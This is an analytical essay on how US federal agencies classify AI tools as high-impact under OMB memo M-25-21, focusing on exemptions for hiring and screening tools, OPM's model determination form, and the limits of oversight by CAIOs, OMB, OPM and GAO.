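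A second HHS tool handles reports about the safety of children who have left the refugee office's care. In the 2024 entry, HHS wrote that the AI would recommend which reports to read first. In the 2025 entry for what seems to be the same tool, HHS mentioned only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and determined that this use was not high-impact either. The new label is reasonable if HHS removed the prioritizing feature, but probably wrong if HHS only stopped mentioning it, because a report ranked low may go unread for a long time.

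The HHS entry most like hiring is "Scholarship Insight", an AI tool still in development that would read nursing scholarship applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS did not list it as presumed high-impact, although OMB's definition includes access to education. If people read only the essays that survive the first cut, the AI's score is a principal basis for rejecting the rest.

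### Similar facts, different labels

Homeland Security exempted more AI uses than HHS did. In January 2026, it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). HHS had 13 that were presumed high-impact but determined not to be. If OMB's file kept the January labels, these two departments made more than half of the government's 110 exemptions.

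Homeland Security's narrow reading of "a principal basis" predates the Trump administration's rules. Just Security, a law and policy site, had already criticized it under the Biden-era categories, arguing that a principal basis need only be an important factor in a decision, not the predominant one.

Within the Department of Homeland Security, ICE and CBP seem to have read "principal basis" differently. ICE exempted any use presumed to be high-impact if it did not consider the output the principal basis for a decision. Brookings found that CBP labeled such uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the "sole basis". CBP's approach is closer to OMB's wording, which refers to "a" principal basis. At the Justice Department, two offices appear to have given opposite labels to the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend.

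In Homeland Security's July 2026 inventory update, CBP changed a tool that verifies travelers' identities from high-impact to exempt, gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had previously reported (FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026)). OMB asks agencies to report safeguards only for deployed high-impact uses, so CBP could delete that information once it had changed the label. The public therefore learns least about a tool when the agency has made a debatable decision about it.

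Most labels did not change, however. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 stayed in the stricter category and 32 left it, while only eight other uses moved into it. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

### Hiring tools in the inventory

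The inventory is the best public evidence on Starr's claim that agencies were too cautious about AI in hiring, but nobody appears to have published a count of the hiring tools it lists.

Agencies have probably listed few uses of AI in hiring. AI Analytics lists 12 topic areas in order of size, ending with cybersecurity at 53 uses. Human resources is not among them, so it probably has 53 uses or fewer, and some of those are likely to concern training or pay. Agencies also left the topic blank for many uses, which could include a few more in hiring.

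AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* covers the 115 high-impact uses for which agencies filled in the vendor field. Two of them are HR tools:

- ICE reported an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool", which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates. ICE started using it in January 2026 and had retired it by July. FedScoop could not establish whether it was connected to the tool that had sent recruits to the wrong training the previous autumn.
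- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, reported an "Automatically-Scored Writing Assessment" from the testing company PDRI. The agency had deployed it but did not state whether people could appeal.

Both labels fit Starr's account, but this list contains only high-impact uses, so it could not have included a hiring tool with any other label. The labels also look sensible, because both tools produce scores and OMB presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening is high-impact. ICE regularly exempted other tools, so it probably didn't label this one high-impact merely because it was afraid to use the exemption.

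The label also did not stop ICE from using the tool. When ICE reported it as deployed, the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review were still in progress. This was allowed because OMB's deadline for completing them was more than two months away, but it suggests that ICE was not being overly cautious.

At least one HR-related tool did not have the high-impact label. HHS's Administration for Children and Families uses AI to find position descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programs. FedScoop describes HHS's two high-impact uses, and this is not one of them. So one large department had already decided it could use AI on hiring documents without the high-impact label.

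Agencies often used high-impact AI without complete safeguards in other fields too. Brookings, which counted safeguards still in progress as missing, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk-management information. AI Analytics reports that only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses had an established appeal process, but that comparison is less fair because the 445 include pilots and tools in development, which didn't have to answer the question.

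The data therefore don't support the idea that agencies in general were too cautious about the high-impact standard. Far more uses left the stricter category than entered it, and agencies deployed many high-impact tools before finishing the paperwork. Starr could still be right about HR offices. The inventory doesn't show how often an office gave up on an AI tool before starting a project, because the office would have had nothing to report. OPM could have strengthened his case by counting the HR entries in OMB's file by label and publishing the result with the memo.

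### Writing a determination

If an HR office now wants to exempt an AI résumé screener for accountant jobs, the responsible official can start from Kupor's model form. The form includes ready-made descriptions of what the tool does, such as matching applications to requirements or scoring candidates. The official fills in the facts of the workflow, particularly how people review and adopt the AI's output, then ticks a box for "high-impact" or "not high-impact".

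The form also includes a sample waiver, which Kupor wants agencies to submit separately. This is a good rule, because otherwise an agency could argue in the same document that the safeguards don't apply and that it should be excused from them.

Separating the documents exposes a drafting mistake. The official bases the determination on the "workflow, controls, testing, and monitoring described above", but for an exempt tool, the form requires a description of only the workflow. Sampling, audit logs and performance monitoring appear in the sample waiver, which is supposed to be a separate document. An official who follows the instructions could sign a statement that relies on tests nobody has described. OPM could fix this by adding a space for test results to the determination.

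The sample waiver is more demanding than the model determination in other ways. It lists the controls that remain in place, has a stated scope and duration, and commits the agency to reassess it at least once a year. The model determination has no end date, so the exemption can continue indefinitely if the tool and workflow stay the same and nobody tests or audits the review.

### From the agency to OMB

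M-25-21 requires the official only to notify the CAIO, but some agencies have stricter procedures. At the FDIC, each division records potentially high-impact uses on a template and the CAIO decides which ones qualify, according to the FDIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Compliance Plan*. Homeland Security's CAIO also reviews each use, according to the DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary*.

OPM's own procedure is stricter than the one Kupor recommends to other agencies. Under the *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ashmore, 2025), OPM first carries out an AI impact assessment. Its AI Governance Board, which includes the general counsel and the senior privacy official, then determines whether the system is high-impact. Even a tool that OPM exempts therefore gets an impact assessment first. Kupor's memo could have recommended the same to other agencies, although they would then save less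 time by exempting a tool.

Kupor chairs that board as OPM's director, so he would also preside over decisions about OPM's own hiring tools. The other members could disagree with him, but they would be applying a standard he has already interpreted in public.

A CAIO can reopen a determination at any time but needs a reason to suspect it is wrong. The form describes how HR specialists are supposed to review applications, and the CAIO may never see an actual file. CAIOs also differ in how much they can investigate. Langevin reports that some have dedicated staff and technical expertise, while others hold the post temporarily or combine it with an unrelated job.

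OMB can request any determination, and it should at least see the classifications once a year, because agencies report in the inventory whether each individually listed use is high-impact. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists no field for the reason, although HHS and Homeland Security published their reasons. Under the guidance, OMB reviews submissions against the required fields, which could identify missing answers but not incorrect ones.

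### What the public can see

M-25-21 requires agencies to publish summaries of both waivers and determinations, but OMB's 2025 guidance sets a deadline and a place on each agency's website only for the waiver summaries. An agency that relied on the guidance alone could easily forget to publish the determination summaries.

Public inventories vary in how much they explain. The Department of Labor publishes a table with each tool's name, description and status, and a "yes" or "no" for whether it is high-impact. When a tool is marked "no", readers can't tell whether OMB presumes that kind of use to be high-impact and the department decided otherwise.

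OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively instead of giving each its own entry. These include writing first drafts of documents, summarizing long reports, and transcribing or summarizing a "virtual meeting or interview", so an agency might report AI summaries of job interviews under a general heading. High-impact uses always need their own entry, but if the agency wrongly decides that the summaries are not high-impact, the public may have no way of finding out that they exist.

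Agencies can leave a use out of the public version if disclosure would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, but not to avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics counts 24 entries for which agencies withheld details.

By early December 2026, no agency appeared to have published an inventory that reflected the OPM memo, so it is not yet possible to tell whether agencies are exempting more hiring tools. Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, before the memo was issued.

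### Who could look at the applications

OPM is the outside body best placed to check whether officials review applications properly. Kupor promises that OPM's oversight of delegated examining will "address AI-assisted processes", but he doesn't say when this will start or what reviewers will look for. They already use a checklist for individual hiring files, and could also ask for the AI's output and the software's access logs.

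This oversight has two weaknesses. It covers only delegated hiring for the competitive service, so it probably won't reach the AI interviews for the Tech Force, which hires under Schedule A. OPM also wants agencies to use more AI and hire faster. Its examiners may still be rigorous, but a finding that many officials approve AI output without reading the applications would embarrass OPM.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is more independent. In an audit published in 2023, GAO compared the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies with federal requirements. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 of them to correct or complete their inventories. The audit mainly checked whether agencies had reported the required information. To test a hiring exemption, GAO would have to examine a sample of applications and find out what officials did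 with them. GAO does not appear to have published such an audit since the memo.

Researchers and journalists could request the full determination under the Freedom of Information Act. How much they learn would depend on how the official filled in the form. Here are two invented explanations for the accountant screener:

- "The tool summarizes applications. HR specialists independently review each application and make the final decision."
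- "In a trial on 300 old applications, access logs show that specialists opened every résumé and transcript. They rejected the AI's conclusion 21 times. Specialists working without AI reached the same result in 28 of 30 sampled cases. We will repeat the trial every six months."

The first would probably look complete to a busy CAIO, but it only repeats the condition for the exemption. The second gives an auditor specific claims to check and gives the agency a reason to reconsider if the next trial goes badly. Kupor requires a "documented factual basis," which seems to mean something closer to the second, but his form would accept either.

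Another solution would be a rule that outsiders can apply more easily. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision-making process than whether it is a principal basis for the decision. An outsider could often make the first judgment from a one-sentence description of the tool. But her test would cover almost all AI used on applicants, including software that only highlights lines in a résumé, so agencies would have to do a lot of extra work for tools that pose little risk.

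Canada and France give the public more information. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) cite Canada's requirement for a transparent risk score and impact assessment for automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens. They also praise a 2016 French law that requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm automated a decision about them and to let them appeal to a human. A rejected accountant would benefit from either rule, but an agency could still argue that its résumé screener did not automate the decision and only helped a person make it.
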